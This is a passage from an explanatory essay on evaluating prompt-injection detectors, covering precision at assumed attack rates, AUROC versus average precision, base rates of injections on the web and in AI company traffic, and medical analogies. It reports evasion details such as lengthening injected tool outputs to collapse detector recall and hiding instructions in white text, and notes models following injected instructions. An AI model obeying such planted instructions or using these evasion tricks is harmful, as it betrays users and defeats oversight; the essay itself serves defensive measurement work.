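Nobody ran a test in which 2% of sessions were attacks. Abbasi and colleagues measured the two error rates on the full test set and put them into the precision formula with π set to 0.02. This amounts to reweighting the sessions so that attacks carry 2% of the total weight. Siblini, Fréry and colleagues (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, give the same calculation in terms of counts:

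Precision at π₀ = TP / (TP + k·FP), where k = π(1 − π₀) / (π₀(1 − π))

TP and FP are the numbers of true and false alerts in the test, π is the test's share of attacks, and π₀ is the chosen attack rate. For the logistic regression, k is about 49, so its 158 false alerts count as roughly 7,800. With 641 true alerts, this gives a precision of 0.076.

An alternative to reweighting is to discard attacks until they make up 2% of the test set. With 825 harmless sessions, that would leave 17 of the 831 attacks, and the result would depend heavily on which 17 remained. An earlier version of the study by Abbasi and colleagues subsampled the attacks, and its interval for the logistic regression at 2% was 2.46 times as wide as the reweighted one. When Siblini and colleagues compared the methods on card-fraud data, the average over 1,000 random subsamples was very close to the result from their formula.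 Reweighting thus gives what repeated subsampling would give on average, without discarding any cases.

Collecting a test set with a realistic share of attacks is often impractical. *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) gives the example of a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000, where a realistic test set would need 10,000 labelled healthy people for each patient. It suggests adjusting the precision by formula and plotting it against the base rate, so readers can find the precision at their own base rate.

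Reweighting cannot make up for a shortage of harmless cases, because it multiplies any error in the false-positive rate. One of the detectors in the AgentDrift test, a classifier that reads the full text of each session, flagged none of the 825 harmless sessions and so has a measured precision of 1.000 at any attack rate. But a detector that flags 0.4% of harmless sessions overall could still flag none in a sample of 825. Allowing for this, Abbasi and colleagues put the lower bound on precision at 0.771 for a 2% attack rate. At a 0.1% attack rate, the same uncertainty would lower the bound to about 0.15. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) likewise warns that the errors caused by a limited test set are often too large to ignore when one class is rare.

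The method also assumes that the detector scores attacks and harmless sessions the same way at every attack rate. Error rates can also change for other reasons. When Abbasi and colleagues hid the names of all the tools to simulate an entirely new set, the logistic regression's false-positive rate rose from 19.2% to 65.7%. At a 2% attack rate, its precision could be no higher than 0.03, even if it caught every attack. When they added 1,200 characters to each injected tool output, the detector's recall fell from 77.1% to 3.3%. At a 2% attack rate, a flagged session would be less likely to be an attack than one picked at random. They did not check whether the longer injections would still hijack an agent, so the drop in recall may overstate what an attacker could achieve.

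### Averaging precision over thresholds

Precision at one threshold says little about how a detector would do at another. Abbasi and colleagues therefore also report prevalence-weighted average precision. The calculation starts at the strictest threshold and lowers it step by step. At each step, it multiplies the additional share of attacks caught by the precision at that threshold, and then it adds up the products:

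Weighted average precision at π = Σ_k (TPR_k − TPR_(k−1)) × precision at threshold k and base rate π

At a 2% attack rate, the logistic regression scores 0.232 and the neural network 0.382, while a detector that assigned scores at random would get about 0.02. Ordinary average precision depends on the share of attacks in the test set, so values from different test sets are not comparable. Siblini and colleagues encountered this problem in fraud detection, where the share of fraud can change tenfold from one day to the next and a falling score may only mean that there was less fraud. Fixing the attack rate π removes that ambiguity, and they advise setting it close to the real rate. On four highly unbalanced datasets, setting π to 0.5 produced model rankings closer to those from AUROC than to those from ordinary average precision.

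Researchers dispute whether average precision is better than AUROC when attacks are rare. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that claimed it was. Of these, 167 cited no source for the claim, and another 135 cited only works that do not make it. McDermott and colleagues argue that the claim is wrong. They prove that both measures average the false-positive rates found by setting the threshold at each attack's score. AUROC weights these rates equally, while average precision divides each rate by the share of all inputs that score above the threshold, so mistakes among the highest scores count for more.

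A ranking of four inputs shows the difference between AUROC and average precision. From highest score to lowest, the inputs are benign, attack, benign, attack, which gives an AUROC of 0.25 and an average precision of 0.50. Swapping either the top pair or the bottom pair raises the AUROC to 0.50. Swapping the top pair raises average precision to 0.75, but swapping the bottom pair raises it only to 0.58.

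The choice therefore depends on which mistakes matter to the user, which the rarity of attacks doesn't determine. McDermott and colleagues recommend AUROC for comparing models without a particular use in mind and for uses where misses do serious harm, and average precision where false alarms are much more harmful than misses. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) agrees that there are "no grounds to call AUROC misleading" when events are rare. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) disagrees for applications that must limit the share of false alarms among detections, because even a small false-positive rate can produce a great many false alarms. Rather than average precision, it favours a measure that maximises recall within that limit, which would suit an analyst who can review only a limited number of false alerts.

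An operator guarding against injections usually faces attacks that are rare but harmful when missed, so neither average fits the problem well. The miss rate and precision at the threshold in use are more informative. Abbasi and colleagues report AUROC alongside the weighted measure, citing the objections of McDermott and colleagues. Reporting both seems sensible for a benchmark with many kinds of reader.

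### Equal accuracy, unequal precision

Two detectors with the same accuracy on a balanced test set can differ widely in precision at a low base rate. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (Singh, Verma and colleagues, 2026) compared a single detector of AI-generated images with an ensemble of three. On 2,000 pictures of faces, half of them synthetic, both were right 94.7% of the time. At a base rate of 1%, the single detector's precision would be 0.565 and the ensemble's 0.128. The next table applies the measured error rates to 100,000 images, of which 1,000 are synthetic.

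| | Single detector | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic images missed | 99 | 40 |
| False alarms | about 690 | about 6,530 |
| Precision | 0.565 | 0.128 |

The ensemble has much lower precision, but it misses fewer than half as many synthetic images. Its deployed risk is lower at any base rate, although it raises about 99 extra false alarms for each extra image it catches. Singh and colleagues report this comparison as a table of precisions at various base rates, which does not show the ensemble's lower risk.

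The figures are also too uncertain to justify three decimal places. The single detector raised only 7 false alarms on 1,000 real photographs. If it had raised 14, its precision at a 1% base rate would have been 0.39. Singh and colleagues also found that the real photographs they checked all shared one JPEG compression setting and the synthetic ones another, so the detectors may have been recognising compression instead of synthetic faces. On a second set of 80 screenshots, they could not distinguish any model's performance from chance. Reweighting does not correct such flaws in the test data, so they affect the precision calculated at every base rate.

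### Fixing the false-positive rate instead

*Passing the Test You Trained On* does not state an attack rate. It compares fifteen prompt injection detectors by the share of attacks each catches at a false alarm rate of 1% on benign inputs. On AgentDojo, that share ranges from 0.5% to 82.2%. The larger Prompt-Guard-2 model catches 69.4% of attacks on AgentDojo but 10.4% on BIPIA. Biswas's planted attacks came from BIPIA, so the lower figure is consistent with the high miss rates he measured. The fifteen detectors' rankings on the two benchmarks are almost uncorrelated.

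Whether 1% is low enough still depends on the attack rate. If 1 tool output in 1,000 contained an injection, the best detector in the AgentDojo comparison would have a precision of 7.6% at that setting.

The comparison also measures the share of tasks that false alarms would stop, which doesn't depend on the attack rate. If an application drops any flagged tool output, one false alarm can stop the user's task. At its default threshold, ProtectAI-v2 flagged 30.1% of harmless outputs in AgentDojo, enough to stop 69.1% of the tasks, since a typical task involves reading three or four outputs. By the same reasoning, a 1% false-positive rate would stop roughly 3% of tasks. For an operator, the share of tasks stopped is a better measure of daily annoyance than precision, because nearly all sessions are harmless and false alarms disrupt them whether or not anyone is attacking.

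False-positive rates may also carry over from one test to another better than detection rates do. Detectors that flagged many harmless outputs in AgentDojo mostly did so in τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service agents, with a rank correlation of 0.67. For the share of attacks caught at a 1% false-positive rate, the correlation was 0.28 and could have arisen by chance. False-positive rates on ordinary text were poor predictors of those on either benchmark. For example, ProtectAI-v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages but 66.9% of the harmless outputs in τ-bench.

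### Where the attack rates come from

Malware researchers dealt with unrealistic attack shares several years earlier. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) tested two well-known Android malware classifiers with excellent published results. It trained both on apps from 2014, 90% of them malware, and tested them on apps from the next two years. When malware fell from 90% of the test apps to 10%, F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) fell from 0.94 to 0.45 for one classifier and from 0.96 to 0.30 for the other.

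The drop was much smaller for versions trained on 10% malware, from 0.62 to 0.58 and from 0.33 to 0.32. These versions probably flagged fewer apps, so missed malware kept their scores low at both test shares. An unrealistic share of malware in the test set therefore inflates scores far more for detectors that raise many false alarms than for those that mainly miss attacks.

Pendlebury and colleagues had evidence for their 10%. Estimates of the share of malware among Android apps ranged from about 6%, according to an industry source, to 18.8% in the large collection from which they drew their sample. The odds that an app is malware are still 3.6 times as high at the top of this range as at the bottom, so the odds that a flag from the same classifier is correct would differ by the same factor.

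The attack rates in the newer tests are based on less evidence. Abbasi and colleagues report results for attack rates from 1% to 10%, and say the size of their test set determined the lower limit. Singh and colleagues call 1% "plausible" for a general stream of images but cite no measurement. Both choices are reasonable as illustrations. But an operator who takes the precision at 1% as a forecast could be wrong by a factor of up to a hundred if the real attack rate is 1 in 10,000.

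Because the attack rates are assumed, the precision figures add no evidence about attackers to what the error rates already provide. A reader can do the same calculation for Biswas's panel and find that, at a 2% attack rate, about 4% of the larger Meta model's alerts on planted hijacks would be real. Printing such figures is useful mainly because it makes the burden of false alarms hard to overlook, and the audit of eleven evaluations suggests that many testers have overlooked it. Weighted average precision adds more, since a reader could not calculate it from one pair of error rates.

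Abbasi and colleagues close with seven recommendations. They recommend that testers report AUROC, weighted average precision and precision at a fixed threshold for several stated attack rates, set thresholds without using test data, and publish the false-positive rate for each kind of harmless session and the recall for each attack pattern. The other recommendations cover tools the detector has never seen, simple text baselines, controls for tests on a second benchmark, and applying the same protocol to released monitors. The separate error rates are the most useful to an operator, whose attack rate may be far below 1%. Abbasi and colleagues do not recommend that testers measure how often attacks occur.

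## What deployments show about base rates and missed attacks

Abbasi and colleagues calculated their precision figures using assumed attack rates. Checking such a calculation against a real deployment requires a record of which flags were right and which events the detector missed. Operators of security software rarely have such a record, but Huang, Wan and Ou (2026) had one for financial data in *Prevalence Determines Precision*.

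### One detector, three pools

Huang and colleagues' detector searches the price of a stock-index future for the jumps that follow economic announcements, and flags a time window if the price moves sharply within two minutes. Public bodies publish the times of their announcements, so the researchers could check the detector's output against an official calendar. They ran the detector on three pools of candidate windows: the US Federal Reserve's meetings, the first Friday of each month (when employment figures usually appear), and the sixth to sixteenth business days of each month (when inflation figures usually appear). The last three rows of the table follow from their counts.

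| | Fed meetings | First Fridays | Mid-month days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate windows | 140 | 200 | 1,569 |
| Share with a real announcement | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.105 |
| Flags | 126 | 122 | 596 |
| False flags | 0 | 11 | 487 |
| False share of flags | 0% | 9.0% | 81.7% |
| Detection rate | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Missed announcements | 14 | 53 | 56 |
| Missed announcements ÷ windows | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.04 |

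The measured precision on mid-month days was 0.183, close to the 0.177 that Bayes' rule predicts. An analyst who treated precision as a fixed property of the detector would have expected 0.955, the average of the results for Fed meetings and first Fridays.

The close match is less impressive than it looks, because the detection rate Huang and colleagues used in the formula was one they had measured on the same mid-month days. They derived the false-positive rate, 0.361, by mathematically analyzing a bug. The detector compared a two-minute price move with the normal variation over one second, so it fired on more than a third of ordinary windows. An analyst who had only the first-Friday results would have estimated a false-positive rate of 11 in 36 and a detection rate of 0.68, and predicted a mid-month precision of about 0.21, which is still a far better forecast than 0.955.

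Testing on the Fed meetings could not have exposed the bug. Every window in that pool contains an announcement, so any detector that flags anything there has perfect precision. Huang and colleagues conclude that a test at very high prevalence provides almost no evidence about false positives.

They also write that the two error rates carry over between pools while precision does not. Their counts support this only roughly, since the detection rate fell from 0.90 to 0.66. The pools contain different kinds of announcement, which may move prices by different amounts, so the counts do not show that prevalence caused the drop.

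Of the three pools, the mid-month pool has by far the worst precision, so its users would complain about false alarms. But it also has the lowest share of windows with a missed announcement.

### Why missed attacks stay hidden

There is no official record of the prompt injections that reached an application. A missed injection raises no alert, and reviewers normally read only what the detector flags. The operator may learn of a miss if the attack does visible damage, but many successful attacks do none, and an attacker who steals data has good reason to hide it.

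In the running example, reviewers who opened all 14,517 daily flags would find 31 attacks. If they took that as the total, they would estimate the base rate at 0.031%, less than a third of the true 0.1%. Dividing 31 by the detection rate of 0.307 gives the right total, but only if the detector catches real attacks as often as it caught the test attacks. It caught 99% of Biswas's jailbreaks, and an operator who divided by 0.99 instead would conclude that about 31 attacks arrive each day.

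Counting confirmed attacks also makes a weak detector look reassuring. If the operator raised the threshold from 0.004 to 0.013, confirmed attacks would fall from 31 a day to 4, even though 100 attacks would still arrive each day.

Antivirus companies have the same difficulty. Sophos' *How much malware is out there, anyway?* explains that harmless files so outnumber malicious ones that analysts would have to examine thousands of files by hand to find one that the detector missed.

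### Estimating the base rate from the flag rate

Epidemiologists often need to know how common a disease is but have only an imperfect test. The share of people who test positive includes true and false positives:

Flag rate = π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR

Solving for π gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

π = (flag rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In an invented example from Sophos, 2,029 of 35,000 people test positive on a test with a detection rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 3%. The flag rate is 5.80%, and the formula gives a prevalence of 3.04%. Sophos gets the same figure by simulation, with a plausible range of 2.74% to 3.36%. At that prevalence, just over half of the positive results are false.

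The correction works there because the test rarely gives a false positive and the disease is fairly common. In the running example, the TPR is 0.307 and the FPR is 0.145. With no attacks, the detector would flag 14.500% of documents. At a base rate of 0.1%, it would flag 14.516%, so the attacks shift the flag rate by only 0.016 percentage points.

A tiny error in the false-positive rate (FPR) outweighs that shift. If the operator believed the FPR was 14.4% instead of 14.5%, the formula would give a base rate of 0.7%, seven times too high. If the operator believed it was 14.6%, the formula would give minus 0.5%. Biswas measured the FPR on 778 benign documents, so it has a sampling error of about 2.5 percentage points either way, which produces an error of about 15 points in the base rate. Measuring the FPR to within 0.016 points would take about 18 million benign documents, all correctly labelled.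 Even if the operator knew the FPR exactly, one day's flag rate would typically vary by about 0.11 points by chance, seven times the shift the operator is looking for.

Raising the threshold does not help this detector. At a threshold of 0.013, it flags only 1% of benign documents but catches only 4% of attacks, so the shift shrinks to 0.003 points. The correction is useful for rare attacks only when the false-positive rate is small compared with the base rate and the detector still catches a good share of attacks.

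Sophos was closer to that situation, since it had set its malware detector's threshold high to limit false alarms. It used files from customers' machines that had reliable labels to estimate a range of plausible values for both error rates, rather than treating the rates as known. It then ran many simulations, each with its own base rate and error rates, and kept those that produced about as many detections as the real detector had. For one week in May 2020, the simulations it kept gave a median base rate of 0.4% (95% interval 0.06% to 0.6%) and roughly 40,000 missed malicious files.

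The top of that interval is ten times the bottom, despite a lot of data and a detector with few false alarms. The method also assumes that the labelled files resemble the rest. Unidentified malware is probably harder to detect than labelled malware. If so, the true base rate and the number of misses are both higher than Sophos estimated.

### Auditing the traffic that passes

A more direct method is to have people read a random sample of the documents the detector passed. The operator uses the sample to estimate the total number of missed attacks, adds the number of attacks confirmed among flagged documents, and divides by the total number of documents to estimate the base rate. This requires no assumption about the detector's error rates, and it also provides an estimate of the miss rate on real attacks.

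Reviewers need a large sample of passed documents, because only about 1 in 1,230 is an attack in the running example. The table shows how many they would have to read, assuming that attacks are independent and reviewers make no mistakes.

| Aim | 1 attack in 1,000 | 1 attack in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% chance of finding at least one miss | 3,700 | 37,000 |
| Number of misses to within about 50% | 19,000 | 190,000 |
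| Number of misses to within about 20% | 118,000 | 1,180,000 |

At one minute per document, reading 19,000 documents would take one person about eight working weeks. The result would be an average over the period sampled, and attackers could change their methods before the review was finished.

Reviewers make mistakes. If they wrongly called 1 benign document in 1,000 an attack, a sample of 19,000 would produce 19 false attacks alongside about 15 real ones. Having a second person read every suspected attack can remove most of those errors with little extra work. Overlooked attacks are harder to correct because nobody looks at them again. Reviewers also need to see the text exactly as the model receives it, since an attacker can hide an instruction in a web page's code or in white letters on a white background.

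An auditor can save effort by sampling passed documents with higher scores more often and giving each one less weight in the estimate. This helps when the detector usually scores attacks above benign documents, as Biswas's language-model judge did with hijacks. ProtectAI-v2 did not usually score attacks higher, so sampling its higher-scoring documents more often would probably be worse than sampling evenly.

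Audits also require stored traffic, which customers may not want a company to keep. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it began keeping all traffic on models of that class for 30 days. It said this would help it detect new attacks and reduce false positives.

### Injections on the public web

Web pages are easier to study than private traffic. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) provide the most useful measurement in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched for 3,963 phrases typical of injections in about half of the October 2025 archive of Common Crawl, an organisation that copies the public web. The search covered 1.2 billion page addresses on 24.8 million hosts and produced 27,860 matches. They checked the matches and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages. Most of the other matches were harmless uses of the same phrases, for example in tutorials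 and news articles about prompt injection.

That is about 1 page in 124,000. The injections were on 285 hosts, or about 1 host in 87,000. The study's headline total of 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages also includes results from two search engines for internet-connected machines. Khodayari and colleagues found those extra pages by searching for the phrases, so they have no count of pages without injections and cannot calculate a rate for these results.

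They describe their result as a lower bound, since the search would miss unusual wording and many injections in other languages. But their definition of an injection is broader than most operators would want. In the full set of 15,387 injections, about 4,100 are meant to protect data or copyright and about 3,100 are meant to identify AI bots. The most common template is an instruction to return random numbers. Only 13 injections are meant to extract secrets or a system prompt, and 157 are meant to make the model issue a damaging command. An operator who worried only about the last two aims would count at most 170 injections, about 1% of the total.

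An agent would also encounter injections at a different rate from the rate per archived page. An archive counts each page once, while agents visit some sites far more often than others, and the study found lower injection rates among the 10,000 most popular domains. About half of the injections were in the technical headers that a server sends with a page, which many applications never pass to the model. The archive also excludes private email, which an attacker can use to target a particular company.

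Most of these injections also fail. Khodayari and colleagues gave 100 of them to 13 models in four page formats and asked for a summary of the page. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs (1.6%). The rate was 3.9% for plain text and 0.2% for raw server responses, although some models failed on the longer formats before producing a usable answer. Biswas's test injections worked about 40% of the time on two small models. An operator who combined a base rate from the web with a success rate from a benchmark could therefore overestimate the damage many times over.

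Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) examined files that describe websites to language models. Among 584,107 files, a phrase search flagged ten as classic injections. Common Crawl's staff read the ten and judged four genuine, about 1 in 146,000 of all the files examined. One of the four contains instructions for the model to bark like a dog and fetch another file, and another contains a request for it to become a catgirl. The other six flagged files were false alarms, some in technical writing about language models.

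The rate of 1 in 146,000 files depends on the definition of an attack, and would be about a thousand times higher if mild steering counted. The search flagged 3,793 files, or 1 in 154, with mild steering such as a request to focus on certain pages. Another 102 files, or about 1 in 5,700, contain promotional instructions, such as an order never to mention competitors. Common Crawl calls its abuse counts lower bounds and says that the share of cases its search finds is unknown. The similarity between 1 in 146,000 files and 1 in 124,000 pages is therefore weak evidence that either rate is accurate.

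Google searched several editions of the same archive and published its findings in April 2026. It matched phrases, classified the matches with its Gemini model, and then had people review the results. Malicious injections increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no number of injections or pages, so readers cannot calculate a base rate from the increase. Its reviewers found little sophistication and few serious attempts at theft. Google expects the number and sophistication of attacks to grow.

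### Flag rates from AI companies

AI companies have better access to real traffic than outside researchers do. They mostly publish flag rates from detectors that look mainly for users trying to misuse a model. These are not base rates for injection, but they show how much a flag rate can reveal.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) presents a detector for Claude that looks for attempts to get dangerous help, particularly with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The detector flagged 0.05% of queries in a shadow deployment, where it scored real traffic without affecting the answers. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the same figure as a refusal rate "on harmless queries" over a month of traffic. The two descriptions are consistent only if nearly all the flagged queries were harmless.

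The flag rate limits both the false positive rate and the base rate, even if nobody knows which flags were right. It equals π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR, and neither term can be negative, so neither can exceed the flag rate of 0.05%. The detector therefore wrongly flags at most about 1 in 2,000 harmless queries, and the attacks it catches make up at most 1 in 2,000 of all queries. If it catches at least half of all attacks of the kind it looks for, such attacks make up at most 0.1% of queries. The same calculation for the running example would put the base rate at no more than 47%. That limit is too loose to be useful, because the detector flags 14.5% of benign documents and the calculation treats every flag as a possible attack.

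Anthropic reports that 0.05% is an 87% drop from the previous version's 0.38%. It describes the older figure as an increase in refusals, and its announcement of that version said the increase on production traffic, compared with having no detector, was not statistically significant. The size of the improvement is therefore rather uncertain. Anthropic also reports that testers found one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, or 0.005 per thousand queries. This is the rate at which testers found a serious weakness, not a miss rate or the rate of attacks in ordinary traffic.

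Anthropic said in June 2026 that Fable 5's detectors triggered in less than 5% of sessions. The detectors cover cybersecurity, most of biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. Anthropic had tuned them to catch some harmless requests so that it could release the model sooner. The share of sessions that triggered a detector therefore can't be used as the share that contained an attack.

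Later updates show that a flag rate can change substantially without any change in attackers. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that in August the company rewrote the rules for its biology detector and retrained it. In testing, the system then switched to a less capable model after biology questions about 85% less often. An outsider who used flags to count attacks would have inferred that attacks had fallen by about 85%. Anthropic says it verified that the new detector still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research content, but it gives no miss rate, so a reader cannot tell whether the number of misses rose.

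When Anthropic redeployed Fable 5 with a new cybersecurity detector, it warned that the detector would flag harmless coding requests more often. But by September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) was reporting that a further update would give some users roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session.

Anthropic's help page for two other models, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, says that their detectors check everything the model reads, including files and search results. A flag can therefore come from text that the user did not write. Since flagged requests can include both these cases and dangerous requests that users typed themselves, their total is not a count of either injections or attempted misuse alone.

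### Pages, requests, sessions and users

A rate per user is usually higher than a rate per message, because one message is enough to count a user. In 2025, OpenAI published both kinds of rate for signs of mental distress among ChatGPT users. These signs are rare events in production traffic, though not attacks, and OpenAI warned that small differences in how it measures such events can significantly change the reported numbers. According to *OpenAI data suggests 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly*, the company found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages, a sevenfold difference. For suicidal planning or intent, Cyber Daily quoted OpenAI's figures as 0.15% of weekly users and 0.05% of messages. The message figure also covers implicit signs and suicidal thoughts, so the definitions differ as well as the units.

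| What was counted | Counted per | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed web injections (Khodayari and colleagues) | archived page | 1 in 124,000 |
| Hosts with such injections (Khodayari and colleagues) | host | 1 in 87,000 |
| Genuine injections (Common Crawl) | llms.txt file | 1 in 146,000 |
| Estimated malware (Sophos) | file from customers' machines | 0.4% |
| Flags by the newer Claude detector (Anthropic) | query | 0.05% |
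| Flags by the Fable 5 detectors (Anthropic) | session | under 5% |
| Possible psychosis or mania (OpenAI) | weekly user | 0.07% |
| Possible psychosis or mania (OpenAI) | message | 0.01% |

Converting an attack rate from one unit to another, such as from documents to sessions, requires knowing how attacks cluster. Suppose an agent reads 20 documents per session and 0.1% of documents carry an injection. If each affected session contained one injection, 2% of sessions would be affected, but if injections always came 20 to a session, only 0.1% would be. In general, if a share π of documents carry an injection and each session has m documents, the share of affected sessions lies between π and m × π.

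The same applies to flag rates. The Fable 5 figure of under 5% is for sessions, while the 0.05% for the newer Claude detector is for queries. A detector that flagged 0.05% of queries at random would be triggered in about 5% of sessions if each session had 100 queries. The roughly hundredfold gap between the two figures may therefore come partly from the difference in units and partly from the broader range of subjects that the Fable 5 detectors block. Readers cannot separate these two effects using Anthropic's figures.

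There is no defensible base rate for prompt injection in application traffic. The web studies count injections in a known number of pages, but those pages are public, and the counts miss an unknown share of injections and include many harmless ones. The companies' flag rates come from real traffic but count false alarms along with misuse. Axelsson had to assume an intrusion rate in 2000, and an operator guarding a language model still has to assume an attack rate or pay for an audit.

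The number of missed attacks depends heavily on the assumed attack rate. At 1 injection in 1,000 documents, the assistant in the running example misses 69 attacks a day. If it read only web pages, with injections at the rate Khodayari and colleagues found, and the detector missed the same share, it would miss about one every two days. Few of those would work, judging by the 1.6% success rate in their tests. An assistant that reads email from strangers could face a much higher rate, and a few determined attackers could raise it quickly.

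## Whether error rates stay fixed when the base rate changes

An operator who applies a miss rate from a test at a different attack rate assumes that the miss rate stays the same. The estimate of one missed web injection every two days depended on this assumption. Medical researchers have checked the same assumption against thousands of studies, and their results suggest caution.

### Two claims about a constant miss rate

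Adding benign documents to a frozen test set does not change the miss rate. In this sense, Biswas is right to call his measures invariant to the base rate "by construction".

The other claim is about the world: when attacks become more or less common, the detector goes on missing the same share of them. Statisticians call the assumption behind this claim label shift. Only the proportions of the classes change, and the scores within each class keep the same distribution. Writing s for the score, and 1 and 2 for two streams or two periods:

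P₁(s | attack) = P₂(s | attack) and P₁(s | benign) = P₂(s | benign), although π₁ ≠ π₂

The first equation holds the miss rate at each threshold fixed as the base rate changes, and the second does the same for the false-positive rate. Abbasi and colleagues state this assumption just before their formula for precision at a 2% attack rate. The assumption is easier to accept in their study because they consider only an attacker who does not adapt to the detector. Of the eleven evaluations they audited, only one tested adaptive attackers. The Rogan–Gladen correction also requires this assumption because it applies error rates measured on one set of documents to another.

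Textbooks tend not to distinguish the two claims. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* advises readers to treat sensitivity and specificity as "inherently stable". It adds the important qualification that study design and the choice of population can in practice make them vary with prevalence.

### Patients who are easier to diagnose

Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978), in *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests*, asked why so many diagnostic tests had proved worthless after an optimistic start. They reviewed a series of investigations and found two main faults: researchers had tried the tests on too narrow a range of patients, and had not always kept the test reading separate from the diagnosis it was supposed to predict.

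A blood test for carcinoembryonic antigen (CEA), a substance associated with cancers of the colon and rectum, illustrates the first fault. *The Radioimmunoassay of Circulating Carcinoembryonic Antigen of the Human Digestive System* (Thomson, Krupey and colleagues, 1969) introduced the test as simple and highly specific. But CEA levels tend to rise as a tumour spreads, so the test finds a larger share of advanced cancers than of early ones. Researchers who try it in a clinic where most cancers are advanced will measure a higher sensitivity than a screening programme would. Cancer is also far more prevalent in the clinic, so sensitivity and prevalence appear to rise together.

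In *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) prefer the name "spectrum effect" to the older "spectrum bias" because a test's accuracy really does vary between groups of patients. Their example is a pregnancy test, which would seem more accurate among visitors to an antenatal clinic than in the wider community. Nearly everyone at the clinic is either clearly pregnant or accompanying someone who is, while the community includes women in the first days of pregnancy.

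Brenner and Gefeller had worked out one form of the effect in 1997, in *Variation of sensitivity, specificity, likelihood ratios and predictive values with disease prevalence*. Many diagnoses put a cut-off on a continuous trait. Diabetes, for instance, is diagnosed when blood sugar is above a certain level. If a test measures the trait with some error, most of the people it misclassifies are close to the cut-off. When the whole population's blood sugar rises, more people have diabetes, and a larger share of them are well above the cut-off, where the test rarely misses them, so sensitivity goes up. A larger share of healthy people are just below the cut-off, so specificity goes down. Brenner and Gefeller found that sensitivity could depend on prevalence about as strongly as the positive predictive value does.

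The label "injection" often depends on a cut-off of this kind too. Common Crawl's count of injections in llms.txt files would have been about a thousand times higher if it had included mild steering. Suppose a tester counts a text as an attack if it clearly tries to override the model's instructions, and a hypothetical detector is more likely to flag a text the more strongly the text tries to steer the model. The next table compares a quiet stream with a hostile one, each of 100,000 documents.

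| Text | Chance of a flag | Quiet stream | Hostile stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering (benign) | 0.1% | 99,000 | 95,000 |
| Mild steering (benign) | 10% | 900 | 4,000 |
| Clear override (attack) | 50% | 80 | 500 |
| Blatant override (attack) | 95% | 20 | 500 |
| Base rate | | 0.1% | 1% |
| Miss rate | | 41% | 28% |
| False-positive rate | | 0.2% | 0.5% |

The detector treats each kind of text the same way in both streams. But in the hostile stream, its miss rate is lower and its false-positive rate is more than twice as high, because both attacks and benign documents use pushier language there.

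Usher-Smith and colleagues simulated tests on populations with different distributions of the underlying trait. When they shifted a bell-shaped distribution so that prevalence ranged from a few per cent to about half, sensitivity and specificity varied by 30% and the likelihood ratios changed tenfold. Prevalence alone was not enough to predict the error rates, because they also depended on the shape of the distribution. At a prevalence of 20%, the bell-shaped population gave a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95%, while a population with two separate humps, one healthy and one ill, gave 98% and 99%.

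They also describe an imaginary family doctor who reads two reports on a new test for bacterial infection. One compares hospital patients with people from another clinic and finds a sensitivity and specificity of 97%. The other studies the general population and finds a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%. At the doctor's prevalence of 10%, a positive result would mean infection 78% of the time under the first report's figures and 50% under the second's. The contrast is somewhat exaggerated, because in the simulation behind the second report, specificity is 95% at a prevalence of 20% and rises as disease becomes rarer, so it should be above 95% at a prevalence of 10%. With a sensitivity of 72%, a positive result would then mean infection more than 60% of the time, though the doctor would still be wrong to rely on the first report.

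### Correlations across 6,909 studies

In 2013, Leeflang and colleagues reanalysed 23 meta-analyses, each pooling studies of one test, and found a statistically significant link between prevalence and sensitivity or specificity in about a third of them. Specificity tended to be lower where prevalence was higher, by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each extra percentage point of prevalence. Sensitivity followed no consistent pattern. Between the lowest and highest prevalence in a meta-analysis, sensitivity and specificity changed by 0 to 40 percentage points.

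Murad, Lin and colleagues (2023) repeated the analysis on a much larger scale in *The association of sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence*. They used 6,909 studies from 552 meta-analyses by the Cochrane Collaboration, which reviews medical evidence. They excluded studies that recruited patients and healthy controls separately, because the researchers in such studies choose the prevalence. Within each meta-analysis, they sorted the studies into four groups by prevalence. They then compared the groups, adjusting for the type of disease, test and clinic and for the risk of bias.

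| Prevalence group | Odds ratio for sensitivity | Odds ratio for specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 1.17 | 0.74 |
| Third | 1.32 | 0.65 |
| Highest quarter | 1.47 | 0.47 |

An odds ratio of 1.47 means that the odds of detecting a sick patient were 47% higher in the highest group than in the lowest. A test that missed 20% of sick patients in the lowest group would miss about 15% in the highest. Specificity changed more. A test that wrongly flagged 10% of healthy patients in the lowest group would flag about 19% in the highest.

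In a second analysis, Murad and colleagues fitted a separate model to each meta-analysis. Both effects had the same direction as in the main analysis, but the estimated fall in specificity was much steeper, so the size of that effect is less certain than the main analysis's narrow confidence intervals imply.

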